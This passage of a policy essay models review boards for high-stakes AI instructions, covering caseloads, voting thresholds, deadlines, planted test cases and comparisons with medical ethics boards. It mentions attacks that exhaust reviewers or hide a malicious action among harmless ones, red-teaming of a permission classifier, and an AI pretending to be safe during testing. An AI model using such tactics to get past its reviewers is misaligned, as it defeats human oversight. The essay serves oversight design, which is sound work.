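At 40 minutes each, the 100 referrals need 67 board-hours a day. *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt* reports that those committees average 3.8 studies in a two-hour meeting, or about half an hour each. At that speed, the referrals would still need 53 board-hours a day.

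One board sitting eight hours a day can hear only 12 of the 100 cases, so the result depends mostly on what happens to the other 88. If the AI carries out all 88 without a hearing, and harmful instructions are spread evenly among the referrals, 9.2 harmful instructions get through each day and the board achieves almost nothing. If the AI refuses all 88, only 2.2 get through, but it also blocks about 81 sound instructions. Refusing is better if the harm from a harmful instruction is more than about 12 times the benefit of a sound one.

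The nine members could also each hear cases alone. Together they could then hear 108 a day, just enough for all the referrals. If each member stopped 70 percent of the harmful instructions they heard, 4.4 would get through. About nine full boards would let through 3.6, but they would need 81 members. If every member also spent an hour reading each file, it would take 21 boards with nearly 190 people.

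### Changing one figure at a time

This table assumes enough boards to hear every referral. Each row changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Harmful instructions carried out per day | Board-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 67 |
| Triage catches 5 of the 10 | 6.0 | 67 |
| Triage catches all 10 | 2.0 | 67 |
| Board stops 50% | 6.0 | 67 |
| Board stops 100% | 2.0 | 67 |
| Board stops 13.6% | 8.9 | 67 |
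| Triage refers 2% but catches no more harm | 3.6 | 133 |
| Discussion takes 20 minutes, with no loss of accuracy | 3.6 | 33 |
| 1 harmful instruction a day instead of 10 | 0.36 | 67 |

The two catch rates matter equally because the calculation multiplies them. Raising either one to 100 percent would still leave two harmful instructions a day. The board's rate is the more worrying unknown. The 13.6 percent is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. A board reading a full file should do much better than one person clicking through prompts, but nobody has measured how much better.

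In practice, the inputs affect one another. Suppose triage refers twice as many instructions and so catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones instead of 8. If the number of boards stays the same, members have half as long for each case. Fewer harmful instructions are then stopped than before if the board's catch rate falls from 80 percent to below 71 percent, since 8 × 0.80 and 9 × 0.71 are both about 6.4.

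*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off for a single reviewer of AI actions who is reliable for 25 cases and then tires. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 42 percent when 64 percent of all actions were sent for review, and 57 percent when every action was sent. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation shows that too many referrals can do harm, but not how many real people can handle.

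### The five problems, compared with medicine

Boards will probably disagree about AI instructions at least as much as ethics boards disagree about research. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, whose agreement on 125 mostly difficult actions had a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but the gap suggests that much of their disagreement was over how much risk to accept, which more information about each action wouldn't settle.

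Principals can also exploit inconsistency more easily than researchers can. A researcher may need weeks to apply to a second ethics board, while a principal can reword a refused instruction and resubmit it in minutes, or split it into parts that each look harmless. But the organisation can easily send a tenth of its cases to two boards and measure how often they agree. We can be confident that boards will disagree on hard instructions, but not confident about how often.

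Excessive caution seems less likely than in medicine, at least on routine cases. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers were also checking less.

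Boards that approve technical changes at financial firms seldom refuse either. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that they approved over 90 percent of the major changes examined by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, and that some boards had never rejected one. The FCA also found that failed changes caused a quarter of the most serious incidents. This doesn't prove that the boards were lax, since most of the changes may have been sound. A board for AI instructions may well start out lenient and become very strict after its first disaster, but that is a guess.

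Delay will be shorter than in medicine but will matter more. A board that sits every day avoids the two-week average wait for a monthly meeting. But if an AI could finish a task in ten minutes, even a one-day wait makes the task take about 145 times as long. Principals will be tempted to combine many steps into one large instruction to queue only once. In software, DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, also reports that outside approval slows teams down and leads them to release larger batches of changes, which are riskier. We can be fairly confident about the delay and somewhat less confident about the larger instructions.

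Deference is likely to be worse. If a staff member needs two hours to prepare each file, 100 files a day require 25 full-time staff. A small staff will leave much of the writing to an AI, perhaps the one whose instructions the board is reviewing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work on attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40 percent of the time when the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer. When the system sent only about a quarter of them, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. No experiment has measured how far a board defers to a file written by an AI, so this prediction deserves only moderate confidence.

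Members will also depend on the file because they often can't foresee an instruction's effects. Effects are hard to foresee even for drugs, which companies have tested on patients before a committee sees them. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that Canada later withdrew 4.2 percent of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, and cites 2.9 percent for the United States. About a third of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 needed significant safety action afterwards, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. A new kind of instruction may not have had a comparable trial, and withdrawing it later won't help if it has already done irreversible harm.

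The AI board does have one advantage here, which is that staff can often run an instruction in a simulation first. This should work well for a change to a computer system, whose behaviour staff can copy, and badly for an instruction whose effects depend on how markets or governments react. Schuett and his colleagues also warn that an AI might pretend to be safe while people test it.

Loss of independence is the problem most likely to be worse for these boards than for medical ones. The principal may appoint the members, pay them and run the computers on which their approval takes effect. A drug company has no such power over an FDA committee. Schuett and his colleagues point out that a company's management can disband an internal board whenever it likes. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but the company may still break it and pay damages. Funding the board in advance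 helps protect its independence. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a $30 million contribution from Meta to an irrevocable trust, which funds the board through 2027. Boards at Google, Axon and the US health department all lost members quickly, so we can be confident about this risk.

### What must be referred, and who writes the file

The first design choice is which instructions the board must see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review of actions that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or external, and of those the system has low confidence about. It recommends automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions. The board should also see instructions that would change the board itself, the triage rule or the AI's willingness to accept correction, since the principal could otherwise use the AI to remove the check. An order to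 stop should never need approval, because an AI that waits for a vote before shutting down isn't corrigible. There is good evidence against sending the board every instruction, but this particular list rests on reasoning.

The board can shorten its agenda by approving classes of instruction in advance, with limits on what each class covers. If 90 of the 100 daily referrals fell into approved classes, one board could review the other 10 in a day. But one wrong approval would let through every harmful instruction in the class. Staff should therefore test each class in simulation before it is approved, including with instructions written to exploit its limits, and keep sending the board a random sample afterwards. This proposal also rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence, though the exemption of some research from ethics review works in a similar way.

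Outsiders should attack the triage rule before anyone relies on it, and some evidence supports this. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier that now replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found that an earlier version missed considerably more on deliberately ambiguous cases than Anthropic had reported.

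The board then needs a file on the instruction. The principal should make the case for it, and staff who don't report to the principal should write a separate assessment, as FDA reviewers do. The assessment should state the likely benefit, the worst plausible outcome, whether anyone could undo it, and what the staff could not find out. Boards don't reliably cover such points unprompted. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study of 104 reviews by American ethics boards, in which half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. When the proposed research carried more than minimal risk, 21 percent of the reviews did not discuss ways to reduce it.

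This is evidence of a gap, but a form may not fill it, because English boards with templates still left headings blank. Staff could refuse to schedule a case until the file is complete. The argument for separate authors rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody has compared votes on joint and separate files.

### How members vote

Members should vote privately after reading the file, then discuss the case and vote again simultaneously. Rosenfeld notes that a few voices often dominate ethics board discussions because of their authority, expertise or personality. The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting in 2007 provides decent evidence for holding the second vote this way. The private first vote extends the same idea, but no review board appears to have tested it. Comparing the two votes would also show how often discussion changes minds, and in which direction.

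The board then needs different thresholds for reversible and irreversible actions. When the possible loss is a thousand times the benefit, the threshold is about a 0.1 percent chance of harm. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 0.5 percent one by reading a file, so the board also needs a voting rule that makes irreversible actions harder to approve.

For example, suppose each member independently votes to approve 30 percent of harmful instructions and 90 percent of sound ones. These rates are invented.

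| Votes needed to approve | Harmful instructions approved | Sound instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 5.3% |

Requiring seven votes cuts false approvals by a factor of more than 20. It would achieve much less if the file misled everyone, and a board that often lacked seven willing members would refuse by default. The case for separate thresholds is strong, but it rests on arithmetic, not a trial. Where possible, the board should instead require the principal to make the action reversible, such as by testing it on a small scale or keeping a backup.

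### Time limits, and what happens when they lapse

A time limit protects principals from endless delay, but it can rush the board. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied the review deadlines that Congress set for the FDA in 1992. If the agency missed too many, it could lose fees that paid for its staff. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, approvals became about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth.

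Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Their odds of getting a new boxed warning were 3.27 times those of drugs approved at other times, and their odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is less certain. The FDA may also have spent longer on difficult drugs, but this wouldn't easily explain why approvals bunched at the deadline, or why the bunching moved when Congress changed the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to 10.

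This is good evidence against deadlines that punish a board for being late. If the board runs out of time on an irreversible instruction, the AI should treat it as refused for now, and the principal should be able to ask for a new date. A reversible instruction could go ahead under monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when referrals exceed it. This shifts the time pressure from the board to the people sending it cases.

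Approvals should expire too, especially when they cover whole classes. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* explains that Japan's conditional approvals for some regenerative medicines end automatically unless the company obtains full approval in time. In Europe, by contrast, companies were late or fell short on their follow-up duties in more than a third of conditional approvals. The Japanese rule shows that automatic expiry is workable, but not that it makes patients safer.

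### Planted cases and overruling

The organisation should regularly plant instructions with known dangers, some among the board's referrals and others among the instructions that triage screens. The AI must be unable to carry them out whatever the board decides. At one planted case per sitting day, the board would see 50 in about ten weeks. If it caught 40 of them, its true catch rate on such cases would probably be between 67 and 89 percent. This measurement would replace the most important guess in the forecast.

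Planted cases are the best supported of these design choices, because Anthropic's test used the same method and exposed a failure that approval rates alone could not have revealed. There is less evidence that they make reviewers more careful. Members may also learn to recognise planted cases, so staff should base some on real near misses. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, which are sensible additions but untested.

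The last choice is who can overrule the board. A refusal should bind the principal, with one appeal to a different panel that sees the first panel's reasons. Schuett and his colleagues mention letting a company's directors override its ethics board if they reach the same majority. That would be dangerous here if the directors are also the principal. They also advise that nobody should be able to remove members for how they decided a case.

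The system itself must enforce the rule. The Singapore Consensus describes agents that pause before a consequential action and resume only after someone has recorded an explicit decision. For a corrigible AI, an important instruction should count as coming from the principal only if the board's approval is attached. Otherwise the principal could order the AI to ignore the board. The evidence from real boards for binding referral and protected terms comes only from individual cases, such as the vaccine committee. The technical part of the proposal rests on reasoning.

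### Whether medical boards are the wrong comparison

A critic could accept the medical evidence and still say that it has little to do with AI. Ethics boards and FDA committees consider detailed plans that people will carry out over months or years, while an AI instruction may be two sentences long and carried out within an hour. On this view, software teams and online platforms are better comparisons because they already make many quick decisions. There is also less medical evidence than there seems to be. Of the 198 papers in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, 74 percent assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

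The critic is right that medical refusal rates and waiting times are almost no help in predicting what an AI board will do, so the forecast takes only the discussion time from medicine. Appeals against online platforms' decisions are a better guide to volume. The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Appeals Centre Europe is built to handle many more cases. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers over 24,000 disputes in a year, about 66 a day. More than half were eligible, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could see the content. But users choose which decisions to dispute, and both bodies normally act after the platform has decided, when the platform can still restore or remove the post.

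The software evidence is less favourable to boards than the medical evidence. DORA found no sign that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes, and recommends review by colleagues, backed by automated tests. Its research relies largely on surveys, and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards. Still, the finding is a good reason not to require board approval for AI instructions that staff can easily test and quickly reverse.

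The analogy with medicine is stronger for the remaining instructions. A drug trial can permanently harm people who had no part in designing it, and reviewers have to decide before anyone knows the result. A board reviewing an irreversible instruction is in the same position. The weaknesses found in medical boards also appear in very different groups, so a board of nine AI experts would probably have them too. Conference committees and grant panels disagree about the same proposals, and code reviewers check less when they have too much to read.
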